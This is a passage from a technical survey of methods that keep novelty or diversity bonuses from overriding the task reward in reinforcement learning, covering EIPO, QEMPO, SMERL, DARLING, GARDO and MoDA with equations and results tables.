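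Many designers avoid the question by not setting a floor. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the bonus weight as typically a fixed number that researchers tune by hand.

### Two policies that learn together

In 2022 Chen and colleagues proposed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, or EIPO, which learns the reference level during training. It trains two policies. The mixed policy $\pi_M$ learns from the task reward plus a novelty bonus, and the task-only policy $\pi_T$ learns from the task reward. The mixed policy has to earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy:

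$$\max_{\pi_M}\;J_\lambda(\pi_M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_T(\pi_M)=\max_{\pi_T}J_T(\pi_T)$$

This is a floor with an optimality ratio of 1. If the constraint held exactly, every permitted policy would have the same task return, and the bonus could only choose among those policies. The bonus therefore has most of its effect earlier in training, while the task-only policy is still poor and the floor is low.

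A multiplier μ turns the constraint into a problem with three nested parts:

$$\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi_M}\;\min_{\pi_T}\;J_\lambda(\pi_M)+\mu\left[J_T(\pi_M)-J_T(\pi_T)\right]$$

The innermost minimization is equivalent to ordinary task training, because the task-only return has a minus sign and minimizing the expression therefore maximizes that return. As the task-only policy improves, the floor rises.

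While the multiplier μ is fixed, the mixed policy receives a reward of $(1+\mu)r_T+\lambda r_D$ at each step, which is equivalent to using a mixing weight of λ/(1 + μ). EIPO starts with μ = 0.5, which gives a weight of two-thirds of λ, and μ = 9 would give a tenth. Because μ cannot go below zero, the weight can never exceed λ, so EIPO cannot correct for a λ that was set too small. The weight also cannot reach zero at any finite μ.

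The update rule compares the two task returns:

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\eta\left[\hat J_T(\pi_M)-\hat J_T(\pi_T)\right]$$

If the mixed policy earns 40 and the task-only policy earns 50, the bracket is −10 and μ rises. If the mixed policy earns more, μ falls and the bonus gains weight. If neither policy has earned any task reward, the bracket is zero and μ does not change.

EIPO therefore doesn't determine the best possible return. If both policies earn 50 on a task where 100 is possible, the constraint is satisfied. EIPO instead compares the agent with one that ignores the bonus and changes as training proceeds, which is sensible for a designer who wants to know whether the bonus is doing harm.

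The program trains the two policies in alternating stages. In one stage, the mixed policy plays, and the program uses the recorded play to improve the task-only policy, which can then learn from rewards it would never have found by itself. In the other stage, the task-only policy plays, and the program improves the mixed policy. μ changes only at the end of this second stage. The program switches stages when the objective stops improving. Switching after every iteration gave worse results, and Chen and colleagues suspect this was because neither policy got enough training.

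To save memory, both policies share the layers that process the game's images. Improving one policy can therefore damage the other, so each stage also trains the policy that is playing, using that policy's own reward.

### Judging one policy by another's play

The update needs the task returns of both policies, but only one policy plays at a time, so EIPO estimates the difference between the returns by reweighting the recorded actions. If the mixed policy would take an action 5 per cent more often than the task-only policy that was playing, that action counts for 5 per cent more. PPO's clipping stops an action from raising the estimate any further once the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies goes above 1.1 or below 0.9.

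Reweighting corrects for differences in the actions the policies choose, but not for differences in the states they visit. Suppose the task-only policy goes straight to a goal while the mixed policy stays in a corridor. The task-only policy's data contains almost none of the states that the mixed policy visits, and reweighting actions cannot add them. EIPO therefore has to assume that the two policies stay similar. The derivation in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that they are identical at the start of each stage that trains the mixed policy. The algorithm doesn't make them identical, and Chen and colleagues leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

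The estimate of the gap in task return is least reliable when the bonus has pulled the mixed policy far away, which is also when the gap matters most.

How far the multiplier μ can move depends on when the program applies its limit of 0.05. The paper describes this as a limit on the slope, which implies that the program applies it before multiplying by the step size of 0.005. One update would then change μ by at most 0.00025. Most of the Atari runs have 3,000 iterations and so at most 1,500 updates, which would keep μ between 0.125 and 0.875 and the effective mixing weight between 0.53λ and 0.89λ. If the program limits the finished step instead, μ can move much further. This difference affects how much of the results can be attributed to the multiplier.

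### A corridor of moving objects

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map like the one they use to illustrate distraction. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch around itself and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at a goal near the top. Each episode starts with objects at new random positions along a corridor at the bottom, so they keep producing an RND novelty bonus throughout training.

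Over five runs, EIPO earned the most. The agent with no bonus earned slightly less, possibly because it never found the goal in some runs. The agent with an ordinary RND bonus was drawn into the corridor and earned less than the agent with no bonus. EIPO's multiplier fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the goal, and rose after about a million steps. Under the update rule, the early fall means that the mixed policy appeared to earn more task reward than the task-only policy, so the bonus was given more weight.

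This is reasonable evidence that the method can work as intended, but its designers built the test map to contain the problem the method solves.

### Sixty-one Atari games

The main test used PPO to train agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method on each game. Most runs lasted about 49 million frames. Chen and colleagues report the probability that a randomly chosen run of one method outscores a randomly chosen run of another on the same game, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method is more likely to outscore the other.

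The RND bonus with a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of beating task-only training (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). It made no consistent difference, much as Taïga and colleagues had found with a different training algorithm. EIPO's probability was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67), a clear advantage, though it still fell behind in about a third of the pairings. These probabilities don't reflect the size of the wins.

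Part of EIPO's improvement comes from a running normalisation of the task reward. Chen and colleagues found that this normalisation made the fixed bonus work somewhat better, and they built EIPO on that version. The table gives mean scores on seven games.

| Game | Task reward only | Fixed bonus | Fixed bonus, normalised task reward | Decaying bonus | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
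| *Elevator Action* | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| *Battle Zone* | 83,826 | 47,128 | 72,117 | 61,939 | 87,478 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 140,334 | 137,036 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |

*James Bond* is the paper's opening example of a game where the bonus does harm, but normalising the task reward was enough to remove that harm. The problem there seems to have been mostly the relative scale of the two rewards. *Elevator Action* and *Battle Zone* are better evidence for the constraint, because normalisation and decay both left large losses on these games and EIPO removed them.

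EIPO's mean score was 9 per cent lower than that of task-only training on *Crazy Climber* and 14 per cent lower on *Amidar*. These scores don't quite support the claim, made in an appendix caption, that EIPO matches or beats task-only training on every game. The paper gives no spread for the means, so the differences may be noise. On *Gopher*, training with the plain fixed bonus scored more than twice as much as EIPO.

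EIPO beat the decaying bonus with a probability of 0.59. The bonus decayed on the same linear schedule in every game, as it would without tuning. EIPO's multiplier rose over training in most games, reducing the bonus's relative weight as a decay schedule would, but it fell in some. On *Carnival*, for example, the bonus gained weight near the end of training and the score jumped. Still, EIPO's modest advantage suggests that a generic schedule already captures a fair part of the benefit.

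They also tried five fixed weights on each of six games and report that EIPO still did better than the fixed bonus. The weight at which the bonus was about as large as the task reward was 388 on *Enduro* and 5 on *Venture*, which gives an idea of how much tuning EIPO saves. The best weight was also hard to guess. On *James Bond*, usually considered easy to explore, a large bonus did better than a very small one.

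EIPO may do better because it changes the weight within a run, as Chen and colleagues believe, or because a second policy learns from the task reward all along. Running EIPO with μ frozen would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such run. It does include Decoupled-RND, which also trains two policies and penalises the mixed one for differing from the task-only one, but has no floor. Measured against task-only training, Decoupled-RND did no better than the fixed bonus with normalised rewards, so keeping two similar policies is not enough to explain EIPO's gains.

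### Games where the bonus helps

The bonus helps on only some of the 61 games, so a method could score well overall by suppressing it everywhere. To check for this, Chen and colleagues separately examined 30 games where they judged that the RND bonus beat task-only training, using them as a stand-in for games that are hard to explore. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and task-only training gets 1.

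| Method | Mean (95% interval) | Median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | 384.57 (85.57 to 756.69) | 1.22 (1.17 to 1.26) |
| Fixed bonus, normalised task reward | 427.08 (86.53 to 851.52) | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.14) |
| Decaying bonus | 383.83 (84.19 to 753.17) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.11) |
| Decoupled-RND | 1.54 (1.09 to 2.12) | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.06) |
| EIPO | 435.56 (109.45 to 874.88) | 1.13 (1.06 to 1.23) |

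EIPO has the highest mean, but the intervals are too wide to rank the four large means. Nearly all of each large mean comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*. Task-only training scored about 0.2 on that game, so EIPO's 2,485 rescales to more than 12,000, which adds over 400 to an average across 30 games. Decoupled-RND scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and its mean is 1.54.

The medians are more informative, and the ordinary fixed bonus ranks first on them. However, the choice of games favors it, because games were selected for its good scores, and some of those scores will have been luck. The list also includes *Breakout* and *Boxing*, which are not hard to explore. The safest reading is that EIPO kept most of the bonus's benefit, including its success on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and that the paper has no good evidence of an improvement on hard games.

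Tests on simulated robots add little evidence, because their task rewards were so frequent that the bonus made no visible difference.

### A bonus that pays for dying

EIPO was less consistent with ICM, the bonus for errors in predicting what an action will do. Chen and colleagues tested this combination on six games with the same starting multiplier and step size as before. In *Kaboom*, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies. These flashes are hard to predict, so ICM rewards the agent for dying. EIPO reduced the loss this caused but did not remove it.

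On *Enduro* the conflict was worse, and EIPO did poorly with the ICM bonus. Chen and colleagues blame its inability to switch the bonus off completely, as the weight λ/(1 + μ) would suggest, especially if μ moves slowly. EIPO did well on the same game with the RND bonus. They suggest that ICM may be a worse bonus, or that the multiplier's settings may need tuning for each bonus. If the settings do need tuning, EIPO has replaced one number that needs tuning with two others, although those two worked for RND across 61 games without adjustment.

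### The best return so far

A second policy is not the only way to get a moving reference level. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, use the highest task return that the agent has achieved in any earlier iteration. The agent maximises the bonus while trying to keep its task return at that level, and the multiplier follows the usual rule:

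$$\mu_k=\mu_{k-1}-\eta\left[J_T(\pi_k)-\max_{j<k}J_T(\pi_j)\right]$$

The task reward then has a weight of 1 and the bonus has a weight of 1/μ, capped to keep the numbers stable.

This rule raises the multiplier μ when the agent's return falls below its previous best. Suppose the step size is 0.1, the best return so far is 1, and the current return is 0.2. The multiplier rises by 0.08 for every iteration the return stays there. A new record of 1.1 lowers it by only 0.01. Since μ falls only when the agent sets a record, the bonus will tend to lose weight over training. Before the agent finds any reward, the bracket is zero, so the bonus keeps its starting weight.

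A running best never falls, whereas EIPO's reference level can fall if the task-only policy gets worse. The running best therefore protects against forgetting, but a lucky measurement can set it too high. If a policy truly earns 50 on average and each measurement has a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 measurements will be around 62.5. With an optimality ratio of 1, the floor would then be 12.5 above the policy's true average, and μ would keep rising although the agent had lost nothing. This may do no harm late in training if the agent needs only the task reward, but early in training it could cut exploration short.

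A running best can also be too low without any sign of it. If the agent has never earned more than 60 out of a possible 100, the floor is 60. EIPO has the same limitation, but it keeps training its second policy to raise the reference level.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method with a bonus called APT, which rewards the agent for reaching states far from others it has recently visited. On the four tasks with sparse rewards, the adaptive weight gave average test rewards of 1 for a simulated half-cheetah, 0.97 for an ant, 1 for a humanoid learning to stand up, and 1 in a grid world. A constant weight of 1 gave 0.27, 0.74, 0.18 and 0.01. These differences are large, but the constant weight was not tuned for any of the tasks, and a smaller one might have done much better.

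They also used two mazes, where the comparison included linearly and exponentially decaying bonuses. In the simpler maze, agents occasionally reached the target early in training. With a constant or linearly decaying weight, the bonus then distracted them and they stopped reaching it. The adaptive weight did better than all three alternatives. The running best should work well in this maze, since a few early successes are enough to raise the floor. The paper cites EIPO but does not compare the two methods.

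### A floor borrowed from another training method

With language models, the reward that standard training achieves can often serve as the floor. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces QEMPO, a method that looks for the policy with the highest entropy whose expected reward is at least that of a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF maximises the score from a learned model of human preferences, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

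Entropy here is the average of −log π(y|x) over the responses y to a prompt x, so it is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. The RLHF model meets the floor, so the constraint is always achievable and the best solution has at least as much entropy as the RLHF model. However, the floor doesn't guarantee how close the reward will be to the best possible, and it is low if RLHF did badly.

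With a multiplier μ, the solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\mu r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with equal rewards get equal probabilities. Fixing μ at the right value is enough to find this policy, unlike in the three-policy example, because entropy favours mixtures and leaves no ties between different policies.

The right value of μ is hard to find because it depends on how many bad responses there are for each good one. Suppose good responses have a reward of 1, bad ones have a reward of 0, and there are equal numbers of each. A floor of 0.9 then requires μ = log 9, or about 2.2. If there are 1,000 bad responses for every good one, the same μ puts less than 1 per cent of the probability on good responses, and a floor of 0.9 requires a μ of about 9.1.

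The theory describes a floor, but in their experiments Pan and colleagues fix 1/μ at 0.004 rather than measuring the RLHF model's reward and adjusting μ to match it. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also uses fixed weights and adds a limit on how far the policy moves from the reference model.

Four models were trained on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. GPT-4o then scored the quality of their answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, and a separate program measured how much the vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure varied across repeated answers. Each cell gives average diversity, followed by quality.

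| Model | RLHF | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4; 6.30 | 42.9; 6.54 | 42.5; 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.8; 5.68 | 43.8; 5.82 | 44.1; 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0; 7.90 | 38.7; 7.92 | 38.3; 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0; 7.80 | 39.2; 7.84 | 39.7; 7.31 |

QEMPO was more diverse than RLHF on all four models and scored at least as well on quality, although the quality differences on the two larger models are within the variation between repeated evaluations. QEMPO-KL scored lower on quality than RLHF on both Llama models. On the larger one it scored 7.31, below the model's 7.67 before this training. The formal floor applies to reward and not to GPT-4o's scores, so a designer can't rely on it to keep those scores at the RLHF level.

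QEMPO was not very sensitive to the fixed weight. On the smallest Qwen model, Pan and colleagues varied 1/μ from 0.001 to 0.01. Diversity stayed above RLHF's throughout, and quality never fell below RLHF's. They did not repeat this test on the other models.

The second set of experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using fresh responses and checking each final answer. With the fixed weight, entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues explain that when the reward term is zero, the model can still improve its training objective by becoming more random, which makes its answers worse. Much the same happens in GRPO when a small diversity bonus takes over on failed prompts.

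Applying the entropy term only to correct outputs fixed this. The sample code is stricter and applies the term only when every response to a prompt is correct. Training became much more stable. The resulting models solved about as many problems as the RLHF model on a single try and more with many tries, with the largest gains on the harder datasets. Nothing in the training enforced the floor on average reward, so accuracy in these runs depended on testing individual answers.

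## Paying the bonus only when the task is done

Pan and colleagues rescued their mathematics runs by applying the entropy term only to correct outputs. Such a rule is a gate: it pays the diversity bonus only if a policy, an episode or a response passes a test of task success. For a response with task reward T and diversity score D, the gated reward is

$$r=T+\lambda\,g\,D$$

where g is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails.

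A Lagrange multiplier changes gradually over training as the average task return rises and falls, and at any moment it puts the same weight on every episode. A gate instead depends only on the current episode, so one answer to a prompt can earn the full diversity bonus while another answer to the same prompt earns none.

With a gate at a task return of 6, the three policies from the earlier example have totals of 10 for A, 6 + 3λ for B and 0 for C. B has the highest total once λ exceeds 1.33, and C never does, however large λ is. Without the gate, no fixed weight would give B the highest total.

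The same reasoning applies whenever the bonus is never negative and the gate requires an expected task return of at least $J_T^*-\varepsilon$. The best policy for the task then has a total return of at least $J_T^*$, while any policy that fails the gate receives no bonus and has a total below $J_T^*-\varepsilon$. The policy with the highest total therefore passes the gate, so it gives up at most ε of task return at any λ.

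Most gates test single episodes or responses instead of whole policies, which weakens the guarantee. For example, a standard method might always work and have a diversity of 0.1, while an unusual method works 90 per cent of the time and has a diversity of 0.8. With an outcome reward of 1 and a gate on correctness, the standard method averages 1 + 0.1λ and the unusual one 0.9 × (1 + 0.8λ). Once λ passes about 0.16, the unusual method has the higher average, so training favours the policy that gives more wrong answers, even though wrong answers receive no reward.

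The possible loss does have a limit. If p* is the best achievable accuracy and no diversity score exceeds $D_{\max}$, the policy with the highest gated total has an accuracy of at least

$$\frac{p^*}{1+\lambda D_{\max}}$$

because each correct answer earns at most $1+\lambda D_{\max}$, and the most accurate policy already earns p* without any bonus. With DIVER's largest bonus of 0.065, at least 94 per cent of the best accuracy survives. With a largest bonus of 1, the limit is half.

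Testing each episode, unlike testing the average, withholds the bonus from any episode that falls below the floor. The mixture that plays A 60 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent meets a floor of 6 on average, so a gate on the average would reward C's diversity, even though C gets no bonus when each episode is tested.

### SMERL's switch

SMERL, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from a constrained problem much like DOMiNO's. One network carries several policies, and a label z picks out one of them. The aim is

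$$\max\; I(\tau;z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_T(\pi_z)\ge J_T^*-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } z$$

where the mutual information I(τ; z) measures how much a trajectory τ reveals about the label. Computing this over whole trajectories is impractical, so SMERL adds up the information in the individual states instead. Kumar and colleagues treat this sum as a lower bound on the true value, but it can be far higher. If every state gives away which of five labels is in force, the sum is log 5 times the number of steps, while a whole trajectory can reveal at most log 5. It estimates each state's share with the discriminator reward described at the start.

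An indicator then replaces the constraint. At each step the agent receives

$$r_T+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\left[J_T(\pi_z)\ge J_T^*-\varepsilon\right]r_D$$

where the indicator **1**[·] is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. This changes the problem slightly. Under the constraint, only diversity matters above the floor. Under the indicator, the task reward still counts there, so λ decides how much of the permitted loss the agent will actually accept.

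Kumar and colleagues first train a reference agent on the task reward alone with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous movements. They treat its return as the best possible and set the floor 10 per cent below it. The program adds up the task reward in each episode and adds the bonus for that episode if the sum reaches the floor. This sum is one noisy sample of the policy's expected return, which is the quantity the formula compares with the floor.

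Kumar and colleagues trained five policies for each of three simulated bodies. The half-cheetah had to reach a target position, and the walker and hopper had to run at a set speed. After training, the researchers placed an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint for a few steps or switched off some motors. They then ran each policy for one episode in the changed environment and kept the policy with the highest return.

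They compared SMERL with the same two rewards added without a gate. SMERL did at least as well in most of the nine combinations of body and disturbance. The exceptions were the walker with failed motors and, to some degree, the walker with an obstacle. The paper plots these results as curves averaged over three seeds, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

Kumar and colleagues tried bonus weights of λ = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10. The best value was 10 with the gate and 0.5 without it, so the gate let them weight the bonus twenty times as heavily. The ratio could be larger, since 10 was the highest value they tried, but the search used only one seed and one obstacle course.

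One table in the paper shows why spare policies help. It lists the returns of the half-cheetah's five policies, for one seed, under pushes of increasing force. The task reward is minus the distance to the target, so returns closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 |
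| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1,196.3 | −669.5 |
| 700 | −1,046.6 | −951.5 | −769.7 | −1,758.8 | −913.9 |

Policy 5 is the best in the normal environment, but under a force of 500 it earns −669.5, while policy 3 earns −283.7. Keeping only the best training policy would therefore have more than doubled the agent's loss under that force.

The same table suggests that the switch may not enforce its floor well. If the reference agent was about as good as policy 5, a 10 per cent shortfall puts the floor near −79.5, and three of the five policies fall below it. Policy 3's −133.1 may be an unlucky measurement, since the policy earned −79.1 with a low obstacle in its path. But SMERL's switch also depends on the return from a single episode, so the same kind of bad luck turns off the bonus during training.

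Subtracting 10 per cent of a negative return puts the floor above the reference agent's own score. For example, a return of −70 gives a floor of −63. Kumar and colleagues presumably subtracted 10 per cent of the absolute value, which gives −77.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that the constrained problem finds policies suited to a class of changed environments. In each of these, the best policy earns a return within ε of the best possible in the training environment and behaves the same way in both. The proof assumes at least as many labels as there are near-optimal deterministic policies, which is far more than five on tasks like these. In the experiments, every method failed most tasks once the disturbance was large, as they expected.

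### How large the bonus should be once the gate opens

A gate sets the lowest acceptable task return, but above that level the agent still maximises a weighted sum. If λ is 1 in the three-policy example, B passes the gate but scores 9 to A's 10. The agent therefore chooses A, and the designer gains no diversity despite allowing a loss of 4 in task return.

A small tolerance can require a large weight. In the earlier example with a single feature x, the task return was 1 − x and the diversity was x²/2. With a floor of 0.9 on the task return, the most diverse policy that meets the floor has x = 0.1 and a diversity of 0.005. Its total is 0.9 + 0.005λ, which exceeds the total of 1 at x = 0 only when λ is greater than 20. Below that weight, the gated bonus does not change the best policy. This may partly explain why SMERL worked best with a weight of 10.

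A very large weight causes a different problem. At λ = 1,000, the total is 5.9 at x = 0.1, but at x = 0.11 the gate closes and the total falls to 0.89. The highest total is at the edge of the region where the bonus is paid, so a slight change in the policy or the environment can remove most of the reward.

The discriminator reward can also be negative, which violates the assumption behind the guarantee. With five equally likely labels, a discriminator that gives the true label a probability of 0.02 produces a bonus of log(0.02/0.2), or about −2.3. At λ = 10, passing the test then lowers the reward by 23 points per step, so the agent gets more reward by staying just below the floor. An accurate discriminator gives each policy an average bonus of zero or more, so the problem should fade as the discriminator learns.

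### Multiplying quality by diversity

DARLING, the method of Li and colleagues from September 2025, removes λ by multiplying the two scores:

$$r(x,y_i)=Q(x,y_i)\times\mathrm{Div}(y_i)$$

Here Q is the quality of response $y_i$ to prompt x, and Div is the response's average distance from the other responses, scaled between 0 and 1. Because Q and Div are multiplied, diversity earns nothing when quality is zero, and the same amount of diversity earns gradually more as quality rises, with no threshold.

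Multiplying quality by diversity can still favor a worse answer. A response with quality 0.6 and diversity 0.9 scores 0.54, while one with quality 0.9 and diversity 0.5 scores 0.45. If the difference in quality is larger than the designer would accept, the bonus dominates the task reward. A gate that requires quality of at least 0.7 would withhold the bonus from the weaker response, but a product rewards diversity whenever quality is above zero.

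Li and colleagues chose multiplication partly because quality and diversity are measured in different units, and a sum depends on how the designer converts between them. Doubling every quality score can change the ranking under a sum but not under a product. However, the ranking under a product depends on where the quality scale has its zero. Subtracting 0.5 from both quality scores in the example gives products of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which reverses the order. The same subtraction would not change the ranking under a sum.

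The product of quality and diversity depends on where zero falls on the quality scale. Many reward models learn only from people's comparisons of responses, which don't determine that point, since adding 10 to every score would fit the same comparisons equally well. When a quality score is negative, multiplication penalises diversity. For example, a response with quality −1 scores −0.9 if it is unusual, with a diversity of 0.9, and −0.2 if it is common, with a diversity of 0.2.

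Li and colleagues tested adding the two scores after standardising each. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained on 10,000 user prompts. The first three columns of numbers are win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4o, and the last is the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Distinct answers |
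|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 2.08 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.2 | 69.2 | 32.7 | 5.23 |
| Quality times diversity | 55.2 | 68.8 | 31.1 | 5.49 |

The product did slightly better on AlpacaEval and on variety, and the sum did slightly better on both parts of Arena-Hard, where the differences are well within the margins of error. Multiplication removed the need to choose a weight, but these results do not show that it gives better answers.

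Both forms beat training on quality alone on two of the three quality tests, but this comparison overstates DARLING's advantage because its version of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, while the quality-only baseline keeps it. When Li and colleagues also removed the division from the baseline, its AlpacaEval score rose to 52.6 and its creative-writing score to 68.1. DARLING's lead in creative writing nearly disappeared, and its lead on AlpacaEval shrank from 6.5 points to 2.6. DARLING kept its advantage in variety, since the corrected baseline gave only 2.28 distinct answers.

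Removing the division mattered even more for DARLING itself, whose count of distinct answers rose from 3.35 to 5.49. Li and colleagues blame magnified noise, as He and colleagues did for images. The formula suggests a further reason. If all the responses to a prompt have the same quality Q, dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$A_i=\frac{Q\,(D_i-\bar D)}{Q\,\sigma_D}=\frac{D_i-\bar D}{\sigma_D}$$

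for any positive Q. The quality score cancels just as λ did in the weighted sum, so a group of uniformly poor answers receives the same push towards diversity as a group of excellent ones. Without the division, the push is proportional to Q, as the designer intended.

In mathematics, Q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the product is zero for every wrong answer. Unlike DIVER's rule, the product gives no reward for correctness alone. Suppose seven of eight responses solve a problem in the same way and the eighth is wrong. Each correct response differs from one of the other seven, so it earns 1/7 if the diversity score needs no further scaling. If the eighth response were also correct and used the same method, all eight would earn zero.

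Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems and tested it on four sets of competition problems. DARLING solved 26.9 per cent on a single try and 61.0 per cent with 128 tries per problem, compared with 23.4 and 53.4 per cent for GRPO. On the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, DARLING led by 1.9 percentage points on a single try and 10.2 points with 128 tries. A strict gate can evidently improve both accuracy and variety when the diversity measure suits the task. When diversity was measured instead by counting unshared four-word sequences, the smaller model solved 22.5 per cent on a single try, less than it solved with no diversity reward.

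### Changing the advantages of good images

The rule in GARDO, the December 2025 method of He and colleagues, multiplies only positive advantages by diversity. With $A_i$ for an image's advantage and $d_i$ for its distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, the new advantage is

$$A_i'=\begin{cases}A_i\,d_i & \text{if } A_i>0\\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A vision model called DINOv3 turns each image into a list of numbers, and $d_i$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the closest pair of lists. The "gated" in GARDO's full name refers to a separate component, which penalises moving away from the original model only for the roughly 10 per cent of images whose rewards look least trustworthy.

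As with DARLING's product, a worse image can gain more than a better one. An image with an advantage of 1.2 and a distance of 0.05 gets 0.06, while one with an advantage of 0.4 and a distance of 0.3 gets 0.12.

He and colleagues describe this step as amplifying the rewards of good, unusual images, but it probably shrinks most of those rewards. The average distance between two images from the original model was about 0.22, if the paper reports distances multiplied by 100, and the nearest image is usually closer than that. Positive advantages then fall to a fifth of their size or less, while negative ones don't change. Training would therefore mostly discourage bad images and only weakly encourage good ones.

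They tested the diversity step by removing it from GARDO and keeping the other components. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and each group had 24 images. One task reward scored the accuracy of text in the image. The other, GenEval, scored whether the image had the right objects, colours and positions. HPSv3 was again the independent measure of human preference.

| Version | Task score | Diversity | HPSv3 |
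|---|---|---|---|
| Text task, without the diversity step | 0.91 | 19.89 | 9.22 |
| Text task, with it | 0.92 | 21.60 | 9.75 |
| GenEval, without the diversity step | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 |
| GenEval, with it | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 |

The original model had a diversity of 21.84, so GARDO nearly preserved diversity on the text task and increased it on GenEval, with no loss of task score. This is good evidence that the step protects the task reward, but weaker evidence that distance from other images causes the benefit, because the step also shrinks positive advantages. Multiplying every positive advantage by 0.2, without measuring distances, would separate the two effects, but the paper has no such test.

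The gain may also depend on the training algorithm. With DiffusionNFT, which updates the image model quite differently, the full GARDO method reached 0.95 on GenEval, but diversity fell to 14.57, which was still higher than with DiffusionNFT alone.

### A separate threshold for each prompt

*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) returns to a strict gate but sets a different threshold for each prompt. Its method, MoDA, trains one language model to answer under six numbered roles, with instructions as bare as "You are role 3", and each role learns to differ from the other five. After training, the model gives one ordinary answer when no role is supplied (the standard mode) and varied answers when the roles are supplied (the diverse mode). When the researchers asked for a shade of blue a hundred times, the trained model named 40 different shades and the original model named 18.

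To set the threshold for a prompt, the original model writes five responses and a separate reward model scores them. With $s_{\min}$, $\bar s$ and $s_{\max}$ for the lowest, average and highest scores, the threshold is

$$\tau=s_{\min}+c\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

with c a constant. A response with score s then receives

$$r=b\tanh\left(\frac{s-\tau}{w}\right)+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[s\ge\tau]\,d+\text{penalties}$$

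The first term rewards quality but levels off at ±b, and w sets how quickly. The diversity score d is half the cosine distance to the nearest of the other five responses. The penalties lower the reward when a response exceeds 512 tokens, is in the wrong language, or has formatting faults such as mentioning the role label.

A threshold for each prompt makes sense because reward-model scores are not comparable between prompts. A good answer to a factual question may score lower than a mediocre story. But a threshold based on five samples is unsteady, especially since the formula relies on the lowest and highest scores. If the five scores are 2, 7, 8, 8 and 8 and c is 1, the one bad response lowers the threshold to 3.4, far below what the original model normally achieves.

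MoDA relies mostly on the threshold to maintain quality, because it sets λ to 100. If the nearest response has a cosine similarity of 0.8, then d is 0.1 and the bonus is 10. Unless b is also large, differences in quality above the threshold hardly matter.

To test the gate, the researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B on an ordinary weighted sum with three weights. Accuracy in the table is the average over seven general benchmarks, in per cent. Diversity is how far apart in meaning the responses to open-ended prompts are, also in the diverse mode.

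| Training | Accuracy, standard mode | Accuracy, diverse mode | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, role instructions only | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Sum, weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Sum, weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Sum, weight 100 | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| Diversity only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |

When the diversity bonus is added to the task reward, raising its weight from 1 to 10 cuts accuracy in the diverse mode from 68.0 to 5.7 per cent. This is the clearest recent example of a diversity bonus taking over, and MoDA avoids it even with a weight of 100. MoDA's lead over the sum with a weight of 1 is smaller. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that MoDA had the best accuracy of all the versions and 77 per cent more diversity than role instructions alone, which gives a diversity score of about 0.26, against 0.204 for the sum. No version used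 a weight between 1 and 10, so a carefully tuned sum might have come closer still.

The collapse does not show at all in the standard mode, where the model with a weight of 10 scores 64.5 per cent, slightly more than before training. The paper's main results plot accuracy in the standard mode against diversity in the diverse mode, so the collapsed model would look like a great success there.

A fairer test of the gate is the quality of the model's responses in the diverse mode, which NoveltyBench scores. The table shows each result before and after MoDA training. "With thinking" means that the model writes out hidden reasoning before it answers.

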